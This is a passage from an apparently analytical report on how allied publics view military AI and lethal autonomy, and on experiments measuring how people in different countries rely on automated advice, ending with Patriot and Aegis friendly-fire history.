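| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
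| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

The system that kills on its own got the lowest average rating in every country, and Britain's was the only average below the midpoint. The allies also differ most on this system. Britain and Spain are almost a full point apart on it, while the allies' averages for satellite analysis are all within 0.35 points of each other.

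The question about autonomous destruction described a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that people would object more strongly to an offensive weapon. But the question also referred to "enemy units", which most people would take to include soldiers, whereas the American directive gives the most latitude to defensive weapons that target objects such as incoming missiles.

The same respondents also rated their agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. Average agreement in the seven NATO countries ranged from 6.05 out of 7 in the United States to 6.17 in Germany. Yet in six of those countries, the average rating for a machine that makes such decisions without human control was above the midpoint. Perhaps people make an exception for a machine that defends their own troops, or perhaps they understand "control" loosely, as the Dutch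 advisers did when they treated planning an attack as a form of control. Either way, a poll about the principle alone will overstate how many people would object to a particular system.

In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People who rated none of the uses tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy, so the averages probably overstate public support somewhat, most of all in France.

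### Which averages can be compared

Jungherr and colleagues tested their questions for measurement invariance. Their model fit almost as well when they assumed that each question reflected attitudes equally strongly in all nine countries, so researchers can safely compare how attitudes relate to each other in different countries.

Also holding *τ*, the question's starting point, equal across countries worsened the fit. With all six questions treated as one scale, the fit fell by 0.015 on a standard index, more than the usual limit of 0.010. With separate scales for lethal and non-lethal uses, it fell by 0.009, just inside the limit. It is therefore not safe to compare countries' overall averages for the six uses, but their separate averages for lethal and non-lethal uses are roughly comparable.

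Averaged this way, the table's figures for non-lethal uses range from 4.91 in Britain to 5.24 in Spain. For lethal uses, they range from 4.34 in Britain to 5.07 in Spain, a difference that is probably real. Finland (4.58), Germany (4.62) and the United States (4.66) are too close to rank on lethal uses.

Differences between ratings within a country are more reliable than differences between countries, because a national habit of giving high or low marks largely cancels out when one rating is subtracted from another. In all seven countries, people are less comfortable with a system that destroys units unaided than with one that suggests attacks. The drop is 0.65 points in Germany, 0.56 in Britain, 0.52 in the United States, 0.51 in France, 0.36 in Finland, 0.28 in Italy and 0.25 in Spain. It is about twice as large in Germany and Britain as in Italy and Spain.

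Even the widest gap is a poor guide to individual views. Average British and Spanish acceptance of autonomous destruction differs by roughly half a standard deviation, so a random Spaniard would be more accepting than a random Briton only about 65% of the time.

### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues also measured six attitudes and estimated how each one relates to support for these uses, holding the other attitudes, age, sex and education constant. The table shows the difference in rating, in points on the seven-point scale, associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on each attitude.

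| Attitude | All six uses | Destroying units unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Hawkishness (readiness to use military force) | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Belief that AI is risky for society | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Trust in China, Russia and the United States | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

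People seem to judge military AI largely by what they think of AI in general. The questions about benefits were about matters such as economic growth and government planning, not war, but the answers predicted support far better than anything else. Jungherr and colleagues cite earlier evidence, including a study of Estonia by Lillemäe, Talves and Wagner (2025), that general views of AI carry over into particular uses.

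Principled opposition had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together. It was linked to support for machines that kill without human involvement, about as strongly as the belief that AI is risky but in the opposite direction. Someone who campaigns against autonomous weapons may not object to software that reads satellite images.

Jungherr and colleagues had publicly registered the prediction that people who see AI as dangerous would support its military use less, but found that they support it slightly more. They suggest that some respondents want their own side to have a dangerous technology because adversaries will. They also suggest that people who worry about AI simply consider it important, for good and ill. The way the survey was scored could also explain the result. Agreement counted as a high score on both the risk and the benefit questions, so a habit of agreeing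 with every statement would create a positive link where none exists and hide part of the effect of principled opposition. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right, or whether any of these attitudes causes support.

More hawkish people tend to be more supportive of military AI, but a country's overall hawkishness is a poor guide to its public's support. According to a Munich Security Conference report covered by Stars and Stripes (2025), 63% of Germans but only 29% of Americans say that military force is never justified, yet the two publics rate military AI almost identically. Among the seven allies, the British scored highest on hawkishness but were the least keen on military AI, while the Italians scored lowest and were among the keenest. The hawkishness ranking is only approximate, because nobody has tested whether the questions work the same way in each country,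 but it doesn't support the idea that a more hawkish public will accept more autonomy.

In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrust Russia support military AI more. In Britain and the United States, support is higher among people who trust the United States. These links are clear but small. A Finn who trusted Russia completely would rate military AI only about 0.3 points lower than an otherwise similar Finn who did not trust Russia at all.

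### How the question changes the answer

In February 2026, while Ipsos was still collecting answers, the polling company Public First asked about 10,300 people in Germany, France, the United States, Canada and Britain about the same subject for the news organisation Politico. Its ranking of countries was different. In Germany, 33% wanted their government to allow AI systems that make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, even if the systems were less transparent. The Russian newspaper Kommersant put support in the other four countries at 26%, while Torre News' *One in three Germans in favor of AI-controlled killer bots* (2026) put it at no more than 22%. Both reported that more people in every country preferred humans to decide than AI, from 47% in Germany to 57% in Britain.

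Germany is therefore the most permissive of the five in one survey, but less permissive than France and the United States in the other. Britain is the most cautious in both. Public First asked people to weigh AI against human decisions, with a warning about transparency, while Ipsos asked them to rate a defence system on its own. A drafter who saw only one survey could easily misjudge German public opinion.

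Wording also makes trends hard to read. Torre News mentions a 2021 poll by a campaign against autonomous weapons in which 19% of Germans approved of them. Its questions and sponsor differed from those of the later poll, so the two results don't establish that German support has nearly doubled. acatech's *Germans support new technologies and discover the benefits of AI* reports another survey, undated but held after a federal election, in which three in five Germans rejected the use of AI to control autonomous weapons. acatech's more recent *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026) describes Germans as accepting AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker.

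Some of the apparent inconsistency comes from people whose objections depend on circumstances. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), as summarised by Jungherr and colleagues, distinguish people who object on moral grounds to taking humans out of life-and-death decisions from people who object because of the results they expect. Better evidence about accuracy might persuade people concerned about results but would do little to persuade those with moral objections. The nine-country survey measured only moral objections, so it cannot show how many people would change their minds if a system proved reliable.

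American polls suggest that support for autonomous weapons also depends on whether other countries build them and what the weapons do. In 2025 Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous AI weapons and 39% supported it, but 53% would support it if other countries developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that American defence officials describe their competition with China in much the same way. As early as 2015, an experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found that 41% of Americans supported autonomous weapons presented as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, while 61% supported them when they were presented as protecting American soldiers and working better. Citing a 2024 study by Arai and Matsumoto, the same review reports growing acceptance in Japan, which the nine-country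 survey left out.

Sponsors also choose their questions with a purpose. While the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute, the polling company Morning Consult ran two surveys for organisations interested in the dispute's outcome. The first, reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), found Americans deeply sceptical of military AI and keen to keep humans in control. The second, reported in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026), combined weapons with domestic surveillance, though people may dislike the two for quite different reasons.

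Most respondents had also barely heard of the subject they were asked about. In a September 2026 poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about their military's use of AI in the war with Iran, and four in ten had heard nothing, according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026). In February, American missiles had hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, and much of the early American coverage was about whether AI had picked the target. The nine-country survey's fieldwork ended on 2 March, too early to capture much of the reaction. Opinions based on so little information could change quickly after a well-publicised mistake.

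### Can opinion hold a government back?

These findings could mean that the allied publics think about military AI in much the same way and differ only in degree. Jungherr and colleagues calculate that about 5% of the variation in support is between countries and the rest is between people in the same country. Nearly half of the variation between countries disappears once they take people's other attitudes into account. Spaniards, for instance, think better of AI in general than other Europeans in the survey, which probably explains part of their support for its military use.

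But differences in degree can determine what governments do. Suppose 55% of voters in one country and 45% in another back a deployment. Nationality then accounts for only 1% of the variation among individual voters, yet if both governments followed their majorities, one would deploy and the other would not. The differences are also largest for autonomous killing, where a shared guideline most needs to set a clear limit.

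The British and German governments both seem to have had room to move away from what most of their voters preferred, perhaps because few voters were paying attention. British public opinion is among the most cautious in NATO, but the armed forces minister argued in May 2026 that Britain must be able to take the human out of the loop when required. Torre News reports that the current German coalition's agreement, unlike the previous coalition's, does not expressly rule out lethal decisions without human oversight, although more Germans still prefer a human to decide than do not.

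That room can shrink fast. Defence24's *A shift in Germany. Most oppose military aid to Ukraine* (2026) reports that German support for military aid to Ukraine fell from 59% to 46% in the year to September 2026, even though 82% of Germans still regarded Russia as a military threat. Support was 73% among Green voters and 11% among supporters of the far-right AfD, a much wider gap than any between allied countries in the surveys of military AI. Anews' *German public turns against further military aid to Ukraine in new survey* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of Germans also reject a military leadership role for their country in Europe. Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments, so the parties in government may matter more to a military coalition than the national average.

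Voters may also care about who wrote a guideline. In a February 2026 Politico poll, half of Germans and 57% of Canadians called the United States an unreliable ally, and even in Britain slightly more people called it unreliable than reliable, according to European Pravda's *Poll* (2026). Jungherr and colleagues found no clear link between trust in America and support for military AI outside Britain and the United States. Europeans who distrust Washington might accept a rule's content but still resent its being presented as American.

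Attitudes to civilian AI add to the uncertainty about public support for military AI. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Ruptures and New Realities* (2025) reports that majorities in the United States, Britain, Germany and France already wanted more regulation of AI in 2025, from 62% in Germany to 80% in Britain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45% and 51% of people in six allied countries favoured a pause in developing more powerful systems in September 2026. If people come to see fewer benefits in AI, support for its military use might fall even if armies behave no differently. But if fear of AI also makes people want their own side to have it, support could rise.

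The evidence that allied publics share a way of thinking is stronger than the evidence that national differences constrain governments, since none of these surveys observed a government making a decision. A drafter can reasonably assume that a rule requiring a person to approve lethal force will be easier to defend in every allied country than a rule allowing a machine to act unaided. It is riskier to assume that a public will keep tolerating an exception because its average rating was above 4 in early 2026.

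### From citizens to officers

The surveys are much less useful for writing the details of a guideline. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether AI should identify targets, but not how many people should check them or how long the checks should take. Their results don't indicate whether the Australian public would accept a commander deciding in ninety seconds, and Australia was not among the nine countries surveyed.

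These surveys also cannot predict what officers will do, because the respondents were adult internet users with no target in front of them and no commander waiting for an answer. Surveys of officers and cadets cover the right people but still record attitudes, which may not match behaviour. To find out how people from different countries treat a machine's advice, researchers have to give them advice and watch what they do. One team did this by having people in nine countries identify aircraft with an AI's help.

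## Measuring how people from different countries rely on automation

The nine-country experiment is the largest of its kind, but the first evidence that people from different countries might treat automation differently came from airline pilots. By the 1990s, airlines worldwide were flying the same few models of highly automated aircraft, so pilots with very different upbringings were doing nearly the same job with nearly the same equipment. Comparing them was about as close to a controlled comparison as is possible in a real workplace.

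### What airline pilots said about automation

Robert Helmreich, a psychologist at the University of Texas, led a group that surveyed nearly 20,000 pilots in more than 20 countries about work in the cockpit and watched crews on more than 3,500 flights, according to UT Austin's *UT professor studies influence of cultural factors in complex fields* (1999). Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt published findings on automation in 1997. The size of the national differences surprised the group, as Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues recall in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*.

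Swiss, Norwegian and Swedish pilots scored near the bottom of a 0-to-100 scale of liking and relying on automation, and Brazilian, Mexican and South Korean pilots scored at the top. Pilots from countries with high power distance, where juniors expect not to question their superiors, liked automation more and were more likely to use it under all circumstances. Helmreich and colleagues suggested that some crews treat the computer as a senior colleague whom nobody questions, and considered this clearly inappropriate in many situations.

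For the 17 countries on both scales, the rank correlation is about 0.76, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Switzerland is the main exception, with middling power distance and very little enthusiasm for automation.

The differences look smaller within NATO. Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Germany, the United States and Italy are all in the lower half of the automation scale. South Korea and the Philippines, both American allies, are in the upper half, so a coalition in the Pacific might include a wider range of attitudes than one in Europe.

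These questionnaire answers may reflect employers as much as upbringing, though. An airline can tell its pilots to leave the automation on for most of the flight, so a pilot who reports using it whenever possible may be describing company policy.

### Three countries, 360 students

Shih-Yi Chien, Michael Lewis, Katia Sycara, Jyi-Shane Liu and Asiye Kumru studied how students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey used automation in a simulator. The US Air Force's research office funded the work.

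Chien, Lewis and colleagues first needed a way to compare trust across languages, because earlier researchers had developed their questionnaires mostly on Americans. *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation* (2017) describes the 18-item questionnaire they developed with about 1,000 students and online workers. Nine items measure a general readiness to trust automation, and nine measure trust in a particular system. The questionnaire passed the team's tests of measurement invariance, which check whether the items measure the same thing in different groups, so its results are better supported than most comparisons of national attitudes.

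*The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment the team ran next. In each country, 120 students who had never controlled a drone supervised five simulated ones in two ten-minute sessions. When a drone reached its destination, the student saw a low-resolution picture and had to decide whether to attack. A target finder drew a box around a suspected target, with a red border if the target was likely to be real and a yellow border if that was less certain. A green border with no box meant there was probably no target. Before deciding, the student could wait three seconds for a sharper picture.

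Red and green signals were right 80% of the time for everyone. Yellow signals were right 80% of the time for some students and 20% for the rest. In one of the two sessions, the drones flew twice as fast, so decisions came more often.

Before they started, the Americans reported the most trust in automation (3.69 out of 5), followed by the Taiwanese (3.48) and the Turks (3.26). The gap between Americans and Turks is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, so a random American would score higher than a random Turk about 70% of the time. But the order depends on the question, with the Taiwanese scoring highest on whether automation would perform well and lowest on questions about the kind of task, such as its complexity and risk.

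The students' behaviour differed much less. When the finder marked a target, students in all three countries agreed with it about equally often. With the other factors set aside, nationality explained 0.3% of the variation in agreement, which could easily be chance, while the finder's reliability explained 77%. Part of that 77% arose because students could see for themselves when a box was empty. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the students' ratings of trust in the finder, where nationality explained between 2% and 5% of the variation, about as much as reliability did.

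The Turkish students used the advice less well. They agreed with more false alarms and fewer correct alarms, and made the right decision 76% of the time, compared with 82% for the Americans and 80% for the Taiwanese. Although they trusted the machine least, they also asked for the sharper picture least often, in 42% of cases, compared with 48% for the Americans and 51% for the Taiwanese. Someone who had seen only the trust scores would have expected them to check more, and might have given training in scepticism to the wrong group.

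Even these differences are less certain than they seem. Each of the 360 students completed two sessions, and the statistical tests of behaviour appear to treat these as 720 independent results, which makes chance differences between countries more likely to seem real. The gap in accuracy is large enough that it would probably hold up under a stricter test, but the gap in false alarms might not.

### Which cultural predictions held

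Chien and colleagues derived ten hypotheses from Hofstede's dimensions and from the theory of dignity, face and honour cultures. In the abstract they called the cultural differences consistent with the ten hypotheses, but later in the paper they reported that three had failed. Several of the others have weaker support than "confirmed" suggests.

| Prediction | The team's verdict | What the data show |
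|---|---|---|
| 1. People in dignity cultures start with the most trust | Confirmed | Americans scored highest |
| 2. People in face cultures trust and rely on automation most if their organisation encourages its use | Partly supported | Americans and Taiwanese reported similar trust, and the experiment did not vary encouragement |
| 3. Unreliable automation lowers trust everywhere, but people in face cultures keep relying on it | Partly confirmed | Reliability affected trust regardless of culture; evidence for the rest is weak |
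| 4. After a failure, trust recovers fastest in face cultures and slowest in honour cultures | Partly confirmed | Taiwanese followed the finder's next signal 65% of the time, Turks 62% and Americans 56%, which could be chance |
| 5. People in dignity and honour cultures are more self-confident and so rely on automation less than those in face cultures | Confirmed | Turks relied on green signals slightly less than Taiwanese, but Americans did not |
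| 6. People in honour and face cultures check more | Failed | Turks checked least |
| 7. People in honour cultures take longer to reach the same trust | Confirmed | Turks mostly reported less trust, but nobody measured how long they would need to catch up |
| 8. People in honour cultures abandon automation after a failure, or are slow to trust it again | Failed | Turks followed it about as often as the others |
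| 9. Busy people accept more advice or check less, in every culture | Confirmed | Students accepted more alarms when busy, but checked about as often |
| 10. Information about the automation's purpose affects trust most in face cultures | Failed | Greater reliability did not raise Taiwanese trust in the system's purpose more than other people's |

Of the predictions that cultures would differ, only the first clearly passed a direct test. The ninth prediction, that people everywhere behave alike, also held.

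Chien and colleagues stress how much the three groups had in common. They see the odd Turkish pattern as a reason for more research outside the West, because designers who assume that distrustful people check more could be wrong about some of their users. They also recommend extra training and clearer displays for people from honour cultures. It makes sense to help people who rarely check, but nationality is a crude way to find them. A course only for Turks would miss the Americans who hardly ever looked at the sharper picture. The simulator records every check, so trainers could use those records to find the people who need help.

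### Showing people why the machine wants something

The students also had to keep their drones' routes clear of conflicts. The team varied how much of this task the software did and how much information it showed. One version highlighted a conflict on the map and left the student to find a new route. Another worked out a new route and prompted the student to approve it, without showing the conflict. A combined version highlighted the conflict and proposed a route, so the student could see the reason for the change.

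Chien and colleagues (2020) report finding the cultural effects they had predicted. By their account, people decide whether to use automation mainly by what they can see of how it works, and fall back on trust when the screen shows too little. If that is right, opaque systems should produce larger national differences than transparent ones. A coalition could then narrow the gap between its officers much more easily by changing the display than by trying to change the officers.

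Finding targets and planning routes were two parts of the same simulation, and the participants were almost certainly the same 360 students. Anything unusual about them, such as the different courses they were taking, would affect both sets of results, so the route-planning results are not independent support for the target-finding results.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) covered far more people and more allies. Polling companies recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The samples represented all adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented only city dwellers.

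Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see all the aircraft's features. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

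Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They were most willing to follow a well-trained human, but if the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI. People who had done well in practice switched less often. On AI advice, those with no correct practice answers switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got all five right.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how people's existing knowledge of AI affected their reliance on it. They expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Complete beginners would distrust AI, people with some knowledge would rely on it too much, and experts would know when to check it. To test this, they scored each participant's background in AI by combining familiarity with AI, a two-question quiz, and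 experience with programming and AI applications. The table shows the statistical model's estimates of how likely people were to change their answer on an AI's advice.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

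For the combined score, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + 1.289B - 1.547B^2$$

where *p* is the probability of changing the answer, *B* is the person's background score and *c* stands for everything else, such as age and the difficulty of the round. The squared term lets the curve bend. It reaches its top where *B* is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42.

About three-quarters of the participants scored below 0.31, so in this model most people were on the rising side of the curve, where those who knew more about AI also relied on it more. The raw switching rates peak at a lower score, near the average of 0.23. Either way, a short introduction to AI might well make an officer who knows nothing about it rely on it more.

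The fall at the expert end is less certain. The 16% figure is for a score of 1, but the highest score anyone achieved was 0.86. At that score the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for a complete beginner. The problem is worse for knowledge alone, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on the quiz.

The curve also gives equal weight to changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so it shows reliance rather than automation bias. Among people who had done badly in practice, only about half of the beginners' changes were improvements, which is no better than chance, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background in AI. Experts seem to have followed the AI about as often as beginners did, but were better at choosing when to follow it.

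### How much is left for nationality?

Horowitz and Kahn controlled for nationality so that differences between countries would not distort the curve, but they did not report how large those differences were. Their other figures put rough limits on the size.

In the rounds with AI advice, one of the study's models explained 1.5% of the variation in whether people changed their answers. The model included nationality, age, sex, education, practice score, the difficulty of the round and the description of the adviser. Individual yes-or-no decisions are very hard to predict, so even a small percentage can reflect a meaningful difference. If nationality accounted for the whole 1.5%, a typical country would be about five percentage points above or below the average, and the entire rise from beginner to peak in the combined score is also five points.

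Differences in knowledge would explain little of such a gap. Suppose people in one country averaged 0.30 on the background score and people in another averaged 0.15, a difference of one standard deviation. The equation predicts that the first group would switch only about 1.6 points more often. If the two countries were ten points apart, culture, training, politics or something else would have to explain the remaining gap of more than eight points.

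The experiment is therefore good evidence that a person's AI background affects reliance, but weak evidence for or against an effect of nationality, so it does not prove that allies behave alike.

Differences in when countries adopt a system could also distort these comparisons. Horowitz (2026) argues that automation bias varies over the life of a technology. In an early period of hype, people think a system is better than it is and stop looking for its errors. Two allies that adopt the same system three years apart could therefore show different levels of automation bias in the same exercise. An observer might attribute the difference to national character, even though it could disappear by the next exercise.

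### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer research has added surprisingly little on reliance, given how many people now use AI. *Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), a pilot study in several countries, notes that there is relatively little empirical research on how people adopt AI across cultures.

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) measured behaviour by having Japanese and American participants write professional emails from AI drafts. Some drafts used an indirect style that leaves much to shared understanding, and others were more explicit. The researchers associated the indirect style with Japanese culture and the explicit style with American culture. The Japanese participants kept 90.4% of the indirect drafts and 86.9% of the explicit ones. The Americans kept 94.5% of the explicit drafts and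 93.7% of the indirect ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Everyone kept most of what the AI wrote. The style of the draft made a 3.5-point difference for the Japanese participants, nearly as much as the four-point gap between the two nationalities when each had its preferred style. None of the drafts gave wrong advice about a target, so these figures don't directly measure automation bias. But they suggest that part of what looks like national reluctance to use a tool could be a reaction to its wording. An ally that buys American software might want to test the phrasing of its recommendations as well as their accuracy.

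Differences that appear cultural could also be political. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) found a link between countries' political regimes and how readily their people accept AI, even after accounting for differences in individualism. They studied attitudes, so the link may not extend to behaviour, but it complicates comparisons between countries as politically different as the United States and Turkey.

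### The trouble with country scores

Many cultural predictions about automation start from Hofstede's scores for countries' cultural values, which date from IBM surveys between 1967 and 1973. In *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede’s Cultural Dimensions*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues also measured these values in the students in their study, using a questionnaire designed for individuals. Their results put the countries in a different order from Hofstede's.

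| Value | Hofstede's scores (0 to 100) | The students' scores (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | US 40, Taiwan 58, Turkey 66 | US 1.73, Taiwan 1.96, Turkey 1.56 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | US 46, Taiwan 69, Turkey 85 | US 4.18, Taiwan 3.55, Turkey 3.92 |
| Individualism | US 91, Taiwan 17, Turkey 37 | US 3.48, Taiwan 3.21, Turkey 3.25 |

Predictions based on Hofstede's country scores would have been badly wrong for these students on two of the three dimensions. Turkey has the highest power distance of the three countries in Hofstede's data, but the Turkish students had the lowest. The American students were the most worried by uncertainty, although they should have been the least worried according to his data.

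Chien and colleagues suggest that the students differed from Hofstede's IBM staff in age, education and experience with automation, and that automation in daily life may have changed people's beliefs about it. The newer questionnaire may also work differently in each country, which would make its averages unreliable too. The mismatch is therefore a better argument against applying Hofstede's scores to a particular group than against his description of Turkey in the 1970s.

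Even accurate measures of cultural values would have predicted little about trust. Across all 360 students, general trust in automation had a correlation of 0.19 with individualism, 0.18 with uncertainty avoidance and 0.08 with power distance. Individualism, the strongest predictor, therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust (0.19 squared). The correlations also differed by country. Power distance correlated with trust among the Turkish students (0.21) but not among the Americans or the Taiwanese, and none of the three values predicted trust among the Taiwanese.

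Among the airline pilots, by contrast, countries' scores on power distance and automation had a rank correlation of 0.76. The studies used different people and different questions, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a contrast like this could appear even within one study, because countries can differ for reasons unrelated to differences between individuals. Perhaps airlines in high-power-distance countries happened to have stricter rules about using automation. The country averages would then correlate even if deferential pilots liked automation no more than their less deferential colleagues. Inferring something about individuals from such averages is called the ecological fallacy.

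Helmreich's group got Hofstede's measure of uncertainty avoidance to work only after redefining it as a belief in written procedures and unbreakable rules. Taiwanese, South Korean and Filipino pilots scored highest on the redefined measure, while British, Irish and American pilots scored very low. This difference could matter more to a guideline than any general measure of trust. If it also holds for officers, a South Korean officer might expect a written rule where a British officer would prefer to use judgment, and each might think the other unprofessional.

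Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied airline cockpits, raised a more basic objection. Boeing, which sells the same aircraft to airlines worldwide, funded a survey of the field by Hutchins, Holder and Pérez (2002), *Culture and Flight Deck Operations*. They called the dominant approach "essentialism". *What Do Cultural Dimensions Reveal about Flight Deck Operations?* describes this as the view that culture becomes a permanent part of people early in life and then shows in their behaviour, and traces it to Hofstede. Hutchins and colleagues proposed a "contextualist" alternative, which gives more weight to the setting in which people act.

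The disagreement matters in practice because a coalition has to work around an officer's habits with automation if they come from childhood, but could change them with a different screen, procedure or crew if they come largely from the setting. The experiments on reliability and workload favour the contextualists, because the same students behaved differently when the drones flew faster.

Helmreich and colleagues did not treat nationality as the whole story. They also studied professional and organisational culture, and insisted that no national culture is good or bad for safety. Chien's team answered part of the objection to relying on nationality by scoring each student's values directly, though it still assigned people to dignity, face and honour cultures by nationality. Airline trainers now try to move crews beyond national habits. Pierobon (2026), in *Cockpit Culture Clash*, calls for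 training that gives multinational crews a professional culture that overrides national norms.

### From students and civilians to allied officers

Officers in a coalition headquarters differ greatly from the people in these studies. Chien's students were about 20 years old, and between two-thirds and four-fifths of them were women, while most soldiers are men. That could affect the results slightly, since women in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment were about 3.5 percentage points more likely than men to change their answer on an AI's advice. Participants in both experiments also faced no risk of killing someone or losing their career over a mistake.

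Horowitz and Kahn give several reasons for testing the public rather than experts. They argue that ordinary people's preferences are often a good guide to those of elites, and that fairly junior personnel, not senior officials, would identify aircraft. They see no reason to expect the public to do that task differently. Experts from nine countries would also be hard to recruit, and differences in their training could make the results harder to compare.

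This defence is reasonable for the knowledge curve, which concerns how people in general respond to advice, but weaker for comparisons between allied forces. A coalition needs to know how officers behave after their training, so removing the effects of training would exclude much of what it wants to measure. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that future studies examine people directly involved in national security, and a later version of the experiment used cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy.

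The choice of countries also limits the evidence. The United States and Turkey are the only NATO members in Chien's experiments, and the team chose its countries to be as different as possible. The results can't show whether a Dutch officer would check a target more often than a German one.

Asking people how much they trust automation is also a poor substitute for observing how they use it. The Turkish students are one example, and another comes from a study unrelated to culture. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colours. For one group, its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% during the task, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. The two groups reported similar trust throughout, but they depended on the aid more when it was more accurate. If a coalition surveyed its officers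 before an exercise and found that those from one nation trusted AI less, it still wouldn't know which officers would miss an error.

The quickest way to learn more would be to reanalyse existing data. Horowitz and Kahn's nine countries include the United States and six of its allies (Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea), which makes 21 pairs to compare. Each country supplied roughly 4,400 rounds with AI advice, which should be enough to detect a gap of about three points between two countries. The researchers could publish how often people in each country followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice. The participants were civilians, but people drafting shared guidelines would then have a measure of behaviour on the same task for all seven countries.

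## Allowing for service, unit and training

Behavioural figures for civilians from seven allied countries would still not measure how armed forces change people after recruiting them. That effect can be large. The US Army's Patriot crews and the US Navy's Aegis crews learned to trust automation to very different degrees.

### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot defends places on land, and the Navy's Aegis defends ships. Both use radar to track incoming aircraft and missiles, then guide their own missiles to them. In their 2024 comparison, Kahn and colleagues list almost the same modes for each system. A crew can let the system identify a contact or do so by hand, using the contact's position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The system can also pick out threats and leave the crew to fire, which keeps a human in the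 loop. In the most automated mode, it fires by itself at anything that meets preset criteria, while a person on the loop can stop it. The main design difference is that Aegis has three automatic identification functions that crews can switch on separately, while Patriot has a single automatic identification mode.

The services used these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and stressed how little time a crew has to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Critics said Army training consisted of rote drills when crews needed practice in judgment. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, although analysts later disputed how many Iraqi missiles it had stopped.

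The Navy relied more on its sailors. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do this by hand even while Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the radio query may not be working properly and advises getting as many friendly aircraft as possible onto the contact.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both airmen in a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. They quote a later researcher's conclusion that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and technical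 failures and faulted Patriot's displays and software, so the crews' habits were only part of the cause.

The safety of the Tornado's crew depended on the default settings and drills of one branch of one ally's army, which a survey of American attitudes to automation would not have revealed. Being American did not make the Navy pilot any safer. Before a joint operation, a planner would learn more by asking which mode a particular battery uses, and who can change it, than from such a survey.

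The Navy's approach had gone wrong fifteen years earlier, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian vessels in the Persian Gulf. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

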